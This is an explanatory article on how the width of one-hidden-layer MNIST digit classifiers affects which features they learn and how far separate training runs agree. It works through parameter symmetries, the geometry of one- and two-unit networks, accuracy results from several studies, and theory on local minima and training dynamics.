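# How the width of tiny MNIST classifiers affects what they learn and how far separate runs agree

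## What is a tiny MNIST classifier, and what counts as what it has learned?

A tiny MNIST classifier is a neural network that sorts images of handwritten digits into the ten classes 0 to 9, using one hidden layer of between one and about a hundred units. MNIST is the standard collection of such images. Training starts from random weights, so two networks of the same size trained on the same images end up with different weights. A feature is a quantity computed from the image that helps to tell digits apart. One claim is that very narrow networks also learn different features, because each has room for only a few, and that as the hidden layer grows, separate networks converge on much the same features.

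The idea of convergence comes from work on larger networks. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) asked whether networks that perform equally well have learned the same features or "radically different" ones. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues showed that wider networks learn similar features in their last layer, according to *How does overparameterization affect features?* (2024). Whether this holds for tiny digit classifiers depends a good deal on what "the same features" means.

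### The images and the network

MNIST holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. Every digit was shrunk to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then placed with its centre of mass in the middle of the larger grid. A given pixel therefore has a similar role across images, and a network with no built-in information about shape or position can still classify the digits well.

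The network works in two steps. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the pixels, adds a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the result through the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For unit j, with pixels x, incoming weights wⱼ and bias bⱼ:

zⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ · x + bⱼ), where ReLU(t) = max(0, t)

The output layer then gives each digit k a score, called a logit, which is a weighted sum of the hidden values plus another bias:

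sₖ = aₖ₁z₁ + aₖ₂z₂ + … + aₖₕzₕ + cₖ

Here h is the width, the number of hidden units. The digit with the highest logit is the network's answer. For training, the softmax function turns the ten logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₀) + … + exp(s₉))

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct digit. Ten equal logits put a probability of 0.1 on every digit, which gives a loss of 2.30, while a probability of 0.9 on the correct digit gives a loss of 0.11. Each training step uses a small batch of images to compute which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little that way. This method is called gradient descent, and it is still in ordinary use. In *HalfNet*, for example, Alpaydın (2026) trained a network of 64 ReLU units on MNIST with softmax, cross-entropy and Adam, a popular variant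 of gradient descent.

*Half-Layered Neural Networks* (Alpaydın, 2025) gives the number of adjustable parameters in a network with h hidden units as (784 + 1) × h + (h + 1) × 10, or 795h + 10. Each hidden unit has 784 incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights, and the output layer adds ten biases. A network therefore has 805 parameters when h = 1, 7,960 when h = 10 and 101,770 when h = 128. A classifier with no hidden layer computes ten weighted sums of the pixels. It has 7,850 parameters, only 110 fewer than the ten-unit network.

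These counts can mislead, because a narrow network is short of hidden values rather than parameters. The one-unit network has 785 parameters to shape its feature, which is plenty. But the ten logits depend on the image only through the hidden values, so when h = 1, everything the network uses to choose among ten digits has to fit into one non-negative number.

### What a run and a seed fix

A run is one training of a network from start to finish. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator. The same seed gives the same sequence of random numbers, and so the same starting weights and the same shuffling of the training images. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists both among the things a seed controls. In a clean comparison, the experimenter holds everything but the seed constant, including the data, the width and the length of training.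 Alpaydın did this in the 2025 experiments, with five runs per network on identical training and test images.

The hidden layer makes the seed matter so much. Without a hidden layer, the loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys where a run could get stuck, and every run heads for the same minimum loss. Adding a hidden layer makes the loss non-convex, and where gradient descent settles then depends on its starting point and path. Alpaydın's results fit this. The standard deviation of training accuracy between runs was 0.01 percentage points for the classifier without a hidden layer and 0.18 for the network with 16 hidden units. Even 0.18 is small, but runs with nearly equal accuracy may still have learned quite different things.

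Flipping a single bit in the starting weights can produce as much disagreement between runs as a whole new seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) replicated this earlier finding in networks that classify small colour photographs, although the result depended on how long training lasted. Fixing one source of randomness also does little to reduce the variation between runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of language models with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure rests on five models, so the differences between them mean little. Both results come from networks far larger than a tiny digit classifier, so applying the numbers to one would be a guess.

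A fixed seed does not always guarantee an identical network either. *The FID Lottery* (2026) retrained an image generator 24 times with every seed fixed, and the final weights still differed by about 5 to 6 per cent of their overall size. They differed because several graphics processors working together do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. A small network on one ordinary processor need not have this problem.

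### Weight images, and why raw weights mislead

A hidden unit has one incoming weight per pixel, so its weights can be drawn as a picture on the same 28 by 28 grid. Suppose the picture is bright in a ring and dark in the centre. Ink along the ring raises the unit's value and ink in the middle lowers it, so many images of 0 will give a high value and most images of 1 will give a value of zero. *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, an example in the documentation of the programming library scikit-learn, trains a network of 40 hidden units for eight passes over the data and draws 16 of them this way. According to the documentation, longer training would make the pictures smoother.

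The pictures of one network also overlap a good deal. Alpaydın broke the incoming weights of the fully trained 64-unit network into independent directions and found that the first nine accounted for 60 per cent of the sum of the squared weights, and the first 17 for 80 per cent. So the 64 pictures are largely blends of far fewer patterns.

Some of the differences between the pictures from two runs will be left over from the random start. Certain pixels near the corners are blank in every training image, and a weight on such a pixel has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent leaves it at its starting value unless the recipe also shrinks all weights. More seriously, very different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) explains the two standard reasons.

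One way to change a network's weights without changing its logits is to swap two hidden units, moving each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights with it. The logits stay the same because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A network with h hidden units has h! possible orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten units.

The other is scaling. Suppose a unit has the value 3 on some image and an outgoing weight of 0.8 to the digit 7, so it adds 2.4 to that logit. If we double its incoming weights and bias, ReLU gives 6, and if we also halve the outgoing weight to 0.4, the unit still adds 2.4. On images where the unit gave zero, it still gives zero. Any positive factor works in place of 2, and *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free factor per hidden unit. It also points out that swapping works for any activation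 function, but scaling fails for smooth S-shaped ones such as the sigmoid.

Other changes to the weights also leave a network's predictions unchanged. Adding the same number to all ten outgoing weights of a unit shifts all ten logits equally, and softmax ignores a common shift. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values. The difference between two networks' weights can therefore be large even when the networks behave identically, and a unit with a faint weight image may have large outgoing weights that make up for it. One-unit networks are easier to compare because they have no units to swap. Once the incoming weights of two such networks are rescaled to the same length, their weight images can be compared fairly, except at blank pixels.

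### Three ways for two runs to agree

The loosest kind of agreement between two networks is prediction agreement, the share of test images on which they choose the same digit, right or wrong. It is stricter than equal accuracy, because two networks that each get 500 test images wrong may miss the same 500 or entirely different ones. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call this kind of agreement functional similarity and distinguish it from representational similarity, which compares the hidden values that the networks produce for the same images.

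Two networks can agree internally by sharing a feature space or by sharing individual units. The feature space is the set of all weighted combinations of a network's hidden features. For example, one network might have two units that measure the ink in the top half of the image and the ink in the bottom half, while a second has one unit for total ink and another for total ink with the top half counted twice. No unit in either network has a counterpart in the other, but either pair can be computed from the other by addition and subtraction. An output layer can therefore do the same things with both pairs, and the networks have the same feature space despite their different units. A good reason to care about the feature space is that swapping or scaling units doesn't change it.

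Agreement on individual units is a stricter standard: each unit in one network must have a partner in the other that responds to the same images in the same proportions. Li and colleagues drew this distinction and gave an example of how two networks could meet the looser standard but not the stricter one. One network might use six units to cover a family of features, such as those for human faces, while another covers the same family with five. Pairing the units one to one leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner, even though both networks cover the whole family.

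If two networks share all their units, they share a feature space. Networks can also share a feature space without sharing units, as the ink example shows, except at h = 1, where every combination is a multiple of a single feature. Networks that give the same answers may share neither units nor a feature space. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-unit ReLU networks on a toy problem with two inputs, where the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is on. Gradient descent found six distinct solutions in two families. All six solve the problem, but the two families compute different functions, and the hidden-layer similarities between inputs in one family are nearly uncorrelated with those in the other.

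Theiss and colleagues also proved that, even with the whole function held fixed, the range of hidden representations that can produce it widens as units are added, up to a limit. Extra units can copy one another or cancel out without changing any logits. This complicates the claim that wider networks agree more. The theorem covers which networks are possible, not which ones training finds, and under certain conditions, preferring the smallest weights removes the freedom altogether. But if wide networks do develop similar hidden representations, the explanation must lie in how they train, because computing the same function doesn't require that similarity. Measuring it fairly across widths is a separate problem.

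### Why so small a test bed

*Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) compares MNIST to the fruit fly in genetics, a simple organism with a short life cycle on which researchers can try many things quickly. Studying how runs differ requires many runs, and training a tiny MNIST classifier takes very little compute. The code released with the blog post *Omniscaling to MNIST* trains 256 MNIST classifiers in 15 seconds on one graphics processor, which gives 32,640 pairs to compare.

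According to the post, language models exploit structure in text that MNIST does not contain, and some properties appear only in large systems, so a pattern found on digits is little more than a reason to look for it elsewhere. One commenter on the post calls MNIST a bad place to start because logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layer, already solves it. Greydanus's figures partly support the commenter, with logistic regression reaching about 94 per cent accuracy and larger networks more than 99.

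This objection is a real problem for wide networks. Two networks that are almost always right will almost always agree, whatever features they use, so high prediction agreement on MNIST is weak evidence that they have learned the same thing. The objection is much weaker for networks of one or two units. Logistic regression computes ten weighted sums of the pixels, one for each digit, while a one-unit network computes only one.

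## What can one, two or a few hidden units do on MNIST?

A network with one hidden unit can output all ten digits, but it has to distinguish them by a single weighted sum of the pixels. With two units, the network places each image on a plane, and nine units are enough to reproduce the answers of any classifier without a hidden layer. These results follow from arithmetic, but accuracy in practice also depends on training. There are almost no published measurements for one, two or three units on all ten digits.

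### One unit puts the digits in a row

When h = 1, the network turns each image into one number z, and the logit of digit k is aₖz + cₖ, which is a straight line in z with slope aₖ. The network predicts the digit whose line is highest at that image's z.

Suppose there are only three digits and z measures the amount of ink. The logits are 0 for the digit 1, z − 1 for 7, and 2z − 4 for 8. The lines for 1 and 7 cross at z = 1, and the lines for 7 and 8 cross at z = 3. The classifier therefore predicts 1 when z is below 1, 7 when z is between 1 and 3, and 8 when z is above 3. At z = 2, for instance, the logits for 1, 7 and 8 are 0, 1 and 0, so the prediction is 7.

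Each digit gets at most one stretch of the row, because once a line falls below a steeper one, it stays below as z increases. Some digits may get no stretch. In this example, for instance, a fourth digit with the logit 0.5z − 2 would never win. But all ten digits can win. If digit k has the logit kz − k²/2, the lines for k and k + 1 cross at z = k + ½, and the answer is z rounded to the nearest digit.

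The main obstacle is therefore the weighted sum of the pixels, rather than the output layer. A single sum has to put all the 0s in one range, all the 1s in another, and so on. In the 784-dimensional space of possible images, the borders between answers are parallel flat sheets, like cuts through a loaf of bread. Moving an image in any of the 783 directions along the sheets doesn't change its answer.

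A digit at either end of the row needs only one cut to separate it from the other nine. Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, tested whether such a cut exists for each digit using linear programming, which either finds weights that satisfy a list of inequalities or shows that there are none. The test showed that no such cut exists for any of the ten digits on the training images. So even at the ends of the row, a one-unit network will put some training images on the wrong side.

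ReLU also maps one end of the row to a single point. Every image whose weighted sum plus bias is negative gets z = 0, so its logits are just the output biases cₖ. In the example above these are 0, −1 and −4, so the answer is 1. All these images get that answer with the same probability, however different they look, and the output layer cannot separate them.

In the worst case, the hidden layer outputs zero for every image. The network then gives the same answer every time and scores at most 11.35 per cent, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images show a 1, the most common digit. A network that gives only three different answers can score at most 31.95 per cent, the combined share of the three most common digits, 1, 2 and 7.

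With one hidden unit, ReLU brings no benefit. A classifier with no hidden layer can make the same parallel cuts if its weight images for the ten digits are all multiples of one another. So the best one-unit network cannot beat the best classifier with no hidden layer on any given set of images. Stacking more one-unit layers doesn't help either, because each extra layer can only stretch, flip or clip the same number.

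### Two units put the digits on a map

When h = 2, each image becomes a point (z₁, z₂) in the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. Plotted above that plane, each digit's logit forms a tilted flat surface, and the network predicts the digit whose surface is highest. Two such surfaces cross along a straight line, so the plane divides into regions with straight sides, at most one for each digit.

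The output layer can give each digit k a home point uₖ in the plane and the logit uₖ · z − |uₖ|²/2, where z is the image's point. The network's answer is then the digit whose home point is nearest to z. The rounding rule for one unit works the same way, with home points at 0, 1, 2 and so on. Two units allow far more freedom in arranging the digits, because a digit can have many neighbours in the plane but at most two on a line.

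An image with two negative sums lands on the corner (0, 0), so all such images again get the same answer. If only one sum is negative, the image lands on an edge, where the network works like a one-unit network. The network uses both dimensions of the plane only for images with two positive sums.

This time the clipping can help, because a straight border on the map can correspond to a bent or even a double border among the images. A classifier without a hidden layer cannot produce such borders. Two ReLU units can solve the two-input toy problem of Theiss and colleagues this way.

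Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, proved that in a ReLU network no wider than its input, every connected piece of a class's region extends without limit, so other classes can't surround it. The two-unit case is simple because 782 directions in image space change neither weighted sum, so moving an image any distance along them leaves its answer unchanged. The theorem covers every width up to 784, the number of pixels, so it doesn't distinguish two units from a hundred.

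Two numbers can carry nearly all the information needed to tell ten digits apart. *Robust Image Classification Using A Low-Pass Activation Function and DCT Augmentation* (2020) describes a network with three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Its accuracy on MNIST stayed at about 99 per cent when a layer of just two units was added before the output. A tiny classifier lacks those earlier layers, so its two numbers are clipped weighted sums of raw pixels, which is a much tighter restriction than having only two numbers.

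### Why a few units can do worse than none

Without ReLU, each logit would be a weighted sum of the pixels, as in a classifier with no hidden layer. That classifier's ten weight images can be unrelated, but with two hidden units all ten would have to be blends of the same two images.

In a linear network with h hidden units, the matrix of weights from pixels to logits has rank at most h, so at most h of its rows are independent. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) notes that this limit stops mattering once h reaches the number of classes, here ten, because the network can then compute everything that a linear network with no hidden layer can. Nine units are enough if only the predicted digit matters, because subtracting the logit for 0 from all ten logits changes no prediction and makes the weight image for 0 blank, leaving only nine to represent.

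The same holds for ReLU networks. Pixel values have an upper limit, so a large enough bias keeps a unit's sum positive on every possible image, and ReLU then has no effect. A ReLU network of nine units can therefore give the same answers as any classifier with no hidden layer. With two to eight units, the network has fewer independent weight images than that classifier, but its borders between classes can bend. Arithmetic alone can't show which difference matters more on MNIST.

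The loss of accuracy was larger for a network that Hanada (2026) trained in *Deep Learning for Physicists*. It had two hidden layers of four ReLU units each and was trained by gradient descent on batches of 64 images. It classified somewhat more than 80 per cent of the images correctly, compared with about 90 per cent for a classifier with no hidden layer. It did worst on the digit 5, with fewer than 60 per cent correct. Hanada attributes some of the mistakes on 9s to barely legible handwriting, but the misread 5s were mostly clear. Slow training may explain part of the overall gap, since the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was only 0.001.

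### Telling two digits apart

A network with one hidden unit can distinguish any two digits that a single weighted sum can separate, because the unit can act as a threshold. Hajnal checked all 45 pairs of digits and found that 38 of them can be separated perfectly this way on the training images. The seven exceptions are 8 paired with 2, 3 or 5; 3 paired with 2 or 5; and 9 paired with 4 or 7. Adding the test images changed none of these results.

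Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, tested how many hidden units a network needs in practice to tell two digits apart. The networks had one hidden layer of 2 to 64 ReLU units and a single output. Kumar trained them for 100 passes over the data on five pairs of digits, with three seeds for each width. Kumar counted a width as sufficient if training was stable across the seeds and the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 when there are neither, was above 0.90.

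Four units were enough to tell 0 from 1. For 1 versus 7 and 5 versus 6, networks with fewer than eight units sometimes scored well, but results varied widely between seeds. This instability was no longer noticeable with ten or more units. For 4 versus 9, networks with fewer than 12 units scored below 0.90, and reliable results required 12 to 24 units. Scores on this pair did not rise steadily with width, as 12 units did better than 16.

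The widths of four and ten seem to measure how wide a network has to be before this particular training recipe works reliably, rather than the number of units each pair requires, although Kumar describes them as minimum capacities. The pairs 0–1, 1–7 and 5–6 are among those that Hajnal found separable, so one unit is enough to classify every training image of those pairs correctly. One weighted sum cannot separate 4 and 9 perfectly, but an F1 score of 0.90 is much easier to reach.

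The recipe may well have been too slow. Kumar tried six learning rates and chose the largest, 0.03, because it gave the best scores at every width, so an even larger one might have done better. Small networks can also fail for other reasons. When Hanada trained a two-unit network on the toy problem with two inputs, only about one run in three or four gave a good result, even after 100,000 steps.

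Kumar's study is also one of the few to look at which pixels a narrow network uses. For a network of 24 units trained on 4s and 9s, Kumar made saliency maps by adding 0.01 to one pixel at a time and recording how much the output changed. On a correctly classified 4, the pixels that mattered most lay along the vertical stem and the crossbar. On a 4 that the network mistook for a 9, the crossbar mattered little, and the important pixels lay on the upper stem and in the empty space beside it. The pattern is sensible, but it comes from a few images and a single width, and Kumar did not compare maps across seeds.

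*Single neuron-based neural networks are as efficient as dense deep neural networks* (Khalifa, Hawks and Sejdić, 2019) reports results for networks with a single hidden unit. Each network had to tell one digit from the other nine, and accuracy ranged from 0.932 for the digit 9 to 0.997 for the digit 4. However, the unit came after two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, so its inputs were already complex features. The lower scores are also hard to judge, because always answering "no" would score about 0.90 if the test images kept their natural mix of digits. Khalifa and colleagues balanced the two classes for training, but the test images may not have been balanced.

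They then combined the ten networks into a classifier for all ten digits. It got 84.21 per cent of the test images right. On another 12.79 per cent, more than one network output "yes", which counted as a mistake. A single ten-digit network with 16 hidden units after the same convolutional layers reached 82 per cent, and Khalifa and colleagues conclude that groups of single-unit networks can compete with wider ones. The comparison is weak, because 16 units working directly on the pixels reached 94.35 per cent in Alpaydın's 2025 experiments. The 82 per cent result is probably due more to the training than to the width.

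### Accuracy on all ten digits

Several other experiments report accuracies for narrow networks that classify all ten digits, though their setups differ. Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) trained a layer of 20 sigmoid units as the starting point for a study of noisy hardware, *Internal noise in deep neural networks*. Soucy (2023) used ten sigmoid units in a student poster, *Behavior Analysis of Simple MNIST Neural Net*. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) covers networks with three equally wide hidden layers, trained on only 6,000 images. Wen tried two very narrow layers in a paper on a personal website.

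| Hidden units | Training | Accuracy on new images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mean of five seeds | 92.34% | Alpaydın |
| 4 + 4 | ReLU, learning rate 0.001 | Above 80% | Hanada |
| 5 + 5 | 500 iterations | 47.7% to 74.5% | Wen |
| 8 + 8 | 500 iterations | 78.9% to 82.6% | Wen |
| 10 | Sigmoid, squared error, about 95 passes | 90.92% | Soucy |
| 12 + 12 + 12 | ReLU, 6,000 images, 1,000 passes | 89.9% | *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* |
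| 16 | Mean of five seeds | 94.35% | Alpaydın |
| 20 | Sigmoid, Adam, cross-entropy | 93.9% | Maksimov and colleagues |
| 32 | Mean of five seeds | 96.03% | Alpaydın |

Accuracy broadly rises with width, but the sources use different recipes, so only rows from the same source are directly comparable. In Alpaydın's experiments, adding a hidden layer of 16 units raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points, and doubling it to 32 units added another 1.7. Soucy's network with ten hidden units did worse than a classifier with no hidden layer. Ten sigmoid units can copy that classifier almost exactly by staying in the nearly straight middle of their S-shaped curve, so a shortage of units can't explain the result, and the training probably does.

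The networks with three layers of 12 units classified all 6,000 of their training images correctly but got 10.1 per cent of new images wrong. Widening the layers to 85 units reduced this error to 5.8 per cent. The narrower networks were already wide enough to fit their training data, so their errors were failures to generalise.

Wen's figures are the weakest in the table, since even two layers of 100 units reached no more than 90.6 per cent with the same short training. But they show that the accuracy of very narrow networks can vary widely between trials. With layers of five units, the best and worst trials were almost 27 percentage points apart, compared with less than four for layers of eight.

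What the hidden units compute matters at least as much as how many there are. Alpaydın also tested layers of 256 units with fixed random weights on the pixels, training only a scale and a shift for each unit and the output layer. These networks reached between 92.45 and 93.83 per cent accuracy, depending on the kind of random weights, which was lower than the accuracy with 16 fully trained units.

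*Visualising Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Nam, Mingard and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap in a five-layer convolutional network. When all layers were trained, 20 units in the layer before the output were enough to classify every MNIST training image correctly. With random, frozen features, it took at least 1,000. A wide layer may contain useful features by luck, but a layer of one or two units almost certainly won't, so its performance depends almost entirely on the features it learns in training.

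### What separate runs pick

No published experiment seems to have trained networks with one, two or three hidden units to classify all ten digits from raw pixels over many seeds and recorded which feature each run learned, though there may be one in a forum post or code repository. The closest work on accuracy is *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, which tests widths from one unit per layer upward. Its results for one, two and three units are points on a graph of errors and ranks, which doesn't show what features the networks learned.

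The closest work on features is Soucy's poster, which shows the weight images of the ten hidden units and notes that their shapes changed every time the network was retrained from scratch. The poster does not report how many times the network was retrained or how much the shapes changed. Some of the change could be the same ten units appearing in a different order.

The rows, maps and accuracy limits for one to three units are derived rather than measured, and few measurements on ten digits use fewer than about four units per layer. Different runs of a one-unit network should pick different features, given how such networks train, but nobody appears to have checked this directly on MNIST.

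## Why do very narrow networks pick different features in different runs?

Runs of a narrow network learn different features when the hidden units are nonlinear, when training stops early, and when several features work about equally well. A narrow layer alone does not make runs differ. If the hidden units are linear (they pass on their weighted sums without ReLU) and training minimises the squared error, every run that reaches the minimum learns the same feature space, even with a single unit.

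### A narrow network whose runs agree

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, found every point where training such a linear network can stop. For digits, the target would be 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine, and the error would be the sum of the squared differences between outputs and targets.

The best network with h hidden units can be derived from a linear classifier with no hidden layer. Fitting that classifier by least squares gives ten predicted outputs for each image. The principal components of these outputs are the independent combinations that vary most from image to image. The best network keeps the h components with the largest variance. Each component lowers the error by its variance, so no other choice of h components does as well.

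The gradient is also zero at the other choices, but these are saddles, where the error still falls in some directions, so a small change to the weights is enough for training to continue. With ten outputs and two hidden units, there are 45 pairs of components, of which one is the minimum and 44 are saddles. The proof assumes that the variances all differ and that no pixel is redundant, so MNIST's blank pixels would have to be removed first. Kawaguchi (2016) proved in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that linear networks of any depth and width also have no bad local minima under squared error.

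The minimum loss determines a linear network's feature space without determining what each hidden unit learns. Training can mix the units in any reversible way as long as the outgoing weights undo the mixing, and Baldi and Hornik expected the mixing in trained networks to look "random". With one unit, mixing can only multiply its incoming weights by a number. The narrowest linear network is therefore the most reproducible, because two fully trained runs have the same weight image apart from its scale and sign.

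### What breaks the agreement

Stopping early is the mildest departure from this case. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, showed that linear networks with small starting weights learn one direction after another. The order depends on how strongly each direction in the inputs correlates with the targets. If the starting weights have size ε and the two strongest correlations are s₁ and s₂, then by the time the weights along the strongest direction have grown to about 1, those along the next are of the order of

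ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

With ε = 0.001, this is about 0.03 if s₂ is half of s₁, but about 0.5 if s₂ is 90 per cent of s₁. So runs that stop early should still agree if one direction is clearly stronger, but if the top two are close, the weights keep much more of their random start. Two runs stopped at the same step may also be at different stages of learning, because each can spend a long time near a saddle. Baldi noted in a companion paper that saddles with lower error are harder to escape.

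The proofs by Baldi and Hornik and by Kawaguchi cover only squared error, so they do not show whether a narrow linear network trained with cross-entropy can get stuck in different local minima.

With ReLU, separate runs can learn different features even if the data strongly favour one direction. Suppose a weight image gives positive sums for 0s and negative sums for 1s. Flipping the sign of every weight reverses this. In a linear network, flipping the outgoing weights as well leaves the output unchanged. With ReLU, the original unit gives the 0s a range of positive values and every 1 the value zero, while the flipped unit does the opposite. These are different features because no choice of outgoing weights can turn one into the other. A large bias would remove the difference by keeping both units' sums positive, but training won't necessarily produce one.

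### Many minima for a single unit

Even one nonlinear unit can have very many local minima, points where every small change in the weights raises the error. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1996), in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, proved this for squared error and a unit with the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

The construction starts with one input, one weight w and one training example. As w varies, the error dips where the output matches the target and levels off further away, because the output must stay between 0 and 1. A larger input makes the dip narrower and moves it closer to w = 0. If a second example has a much larger input, its dip is so close to zero that the first example's error hardly changes there, and the second example's error has levelled off by the time w reaches the first example's dip. The total error therefore has both dips, and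 adding more examples in this way gives n minima from n examples.

One illustration uses the inputs 10 and 0.7 with the targets 0.55 and 0.25. The total error has a minimum of about 0.06 near w = 0.01 and another of about 0.30 near w = −1.57. Gradient descent with small steps reaches the lower minimum from any start above roughly −0.5 and the higher one from any start below that.

For a unit with d inputs, Auer and colleagues gave each input its own share of the examples and set the other inputs to zero in those examples. Each weight then has its own set of dips in the error, and every combination of one dip per weight is a minimum. With n examples, this gives (n/d)ᵈ minima, with n/d rounded down, so ten examples with two inputs produce 25. With 784 inputs and 60,000 examples, the count would have about 1,475 digits.

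Those examples are artificial, and Auer and colleagues left open whether natural data can produce so many minima. They also proved that the separate minima disappear if one set of weights fits every example perfectly. That result is of little use here because Hajnal found that no single cut separates any digit from the other nine in the training images.

The error of a logistic unit trained with cross-entropy is guaranteed to be convex only when the unit's value is the network's output. In a digit classifier, the hidden value passes through another layer of trainable weights, so this guarantee does not apply. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that it is easy to construct data sets with many bad minima for one unit. With many inputs, a random start can be almost certain to lead to one of them. Nobody appears to have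 counted the minima of a one-unit network on MNIST.

### How the starting weights steer a unit

Knowing that many minima exist is not enough to predict which feature a network will learn from given starting weights. In *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) worked out which feature each start leads to for ReLU networks with one output, very small starting weights and very small training steps.

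While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero on every image, so the errors stay almost constant. Only a unit's active images, those on which its weighted sum is positive, affect how it changes. Let D be half the sum of its active images with the label +1, minus half the sum of those with the label −1. D is itself a picture with one number per pixel. For a unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, each small step then makes these changes:

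change in w ∝ a × D

change in a ∝ w · D

w turns towards D if a is positive and away from it if a is negative. As w turns, some images become active and others inactive, which changes D. The direction of w therefore climbs the function G(w) = w · D when a is positive and descends it when a is negative. w stops turning at a peak or a trough, and the weights then grow exponentially along that direction until the loss starts to fall. Which peak or trough the unit reaches depends on the sign of its outgoing weight and on where its incoming weights started.

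The two-input toy problem from earlier, where the answer is "yes" when exactly one input is on, is small enough to work through by hand. The input (0, 0) has no effect on a unit without a bias, which leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) with the label +1, and (1, 1) with the label −1. For a unit with a positive outgoing weight, the possible starts lead to these outcomes:

| Starting weights | Active inputs | What happens |
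|---|---|---|
| First positive, second negative but smaller in size | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | The second weight falls until the direction is (1, −1) |
| First positive, second negative and larger in size | (1, 0) | The first weight rises until the direction is (1, −1) |
| First negative, second positive | (0, 1), and sometimes (1, 1) | The direction becomes (−1, 1) |
| Both positive | All three | The pulls cancel, so the unit hardly moves at first |
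| Both negative | None | The unit never moves |

A one-unit network can therefore learn to detect either "first input only" or "second input only", and the signs of its starting weights determine which one. Both features are equally good, and each covers half of the "yes" cases. Unlucky starting weights may also partly explain why only about one in three or four of Hanada's two-unit networks learned this problem well.

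With ten digits, the outgoing weights matter more. At the start of training, the network gives every digit a probability of about 0.1, so an image of digit c pulls on a unit with a strength equal to the unit's outgoing weight to c minus the average of its ten outgoing weights. If the seed gives a unit large outgoing weights to 0 and 6 and small ones to 1 and 7, its incoming weights start to turn towards the 0s and 6s that activate it and away from the 1s and 7s that do. Another seed may produce the reverse. The outgoing weights also change during training, so this calculation gives how the incoming weights first change, not the unit's final feature.

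A unit may have only a few directions it can end up in. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) reports that nearly all studies that followed the training of two-layer networks from start to finish found just one or two. These studies used simplified data, and the number for MNIST is unknown. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) adds that the small number of directions can stop even a wide network from fitting its training data.

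The theory describes real training only in part. To imitate the theory on MNIST, Maennel and colleagues trained a network one unit at a time, always adding the unit that lowered the loss most in a short trial. This gave about the same test accuracy as ordinary training when there were many training images, but the accuracies differed clearly when there were few.

The size of the starting weights matters too. When Maennel and colleagues fitted a curve through five points with 200 units, small starting weights usually produced straight lines between the points, while larger ones produced seemingly arbitrary curves. Ordinary starting weights are larger than the theory assumes, so the seed probably has more influence on the finished network.

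### Units that drop out

A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every training image gets no gradient, so its weights don't change and it contributes nothing. Units can start in this state or reach it early in training, as their weight vectors change direction. For instance, if a unit has a positive outgoing weight and is active only on images labelled −1, its weight vector turns away from those images, and the unit may end up active on none.

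*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) includes a small demonstration with 50 units and two-dimensional data. After the early phase, each unit had aligned with the positive examples, aligned with the negative examples, or died. A 50-unit network can lose several units and still have some aligned with each class. The only unit in a one-unit network can end up in any of these three states, and if it dies, the network gives every image the same answer.

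### When several features would do

Different runs may also learn different features because one feature is often enough to classify an image. In the multi-view model, which Allen-Zhu and Li proposed in 2020, most images of a class contain all the features that identify the class, while the rest contain only one. A network that has learned a single feature can therefore classify most images correctly, and its random starting weights influence which feature it learns.

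Cross-entropy helps to explain why such a network may not learn the other features. For each image, the gradient on the correct digit's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that digit. When p rises from 0.1 to 0.99, the gradient shrinks from 0.9 to 0.01. Once one feature has made the network confident on most images, little gradient is left to develop a second. This matters less in a one-unit network classifying ten digits, which is unlikely to become that confident. It lacks a second feature mainly because it has no second unit to carry one.

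Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested redundant features by training two kinds of convolutional network on images of coloured, textured shapes in which two properties each predicted the label perfectly. After training, a linear classifier applied to the hidden values always recovered colour much better than shape, and shape much better than texture. When colour and shape both predicted the label, the classifier recovered shape less well from some layers than it had before training.

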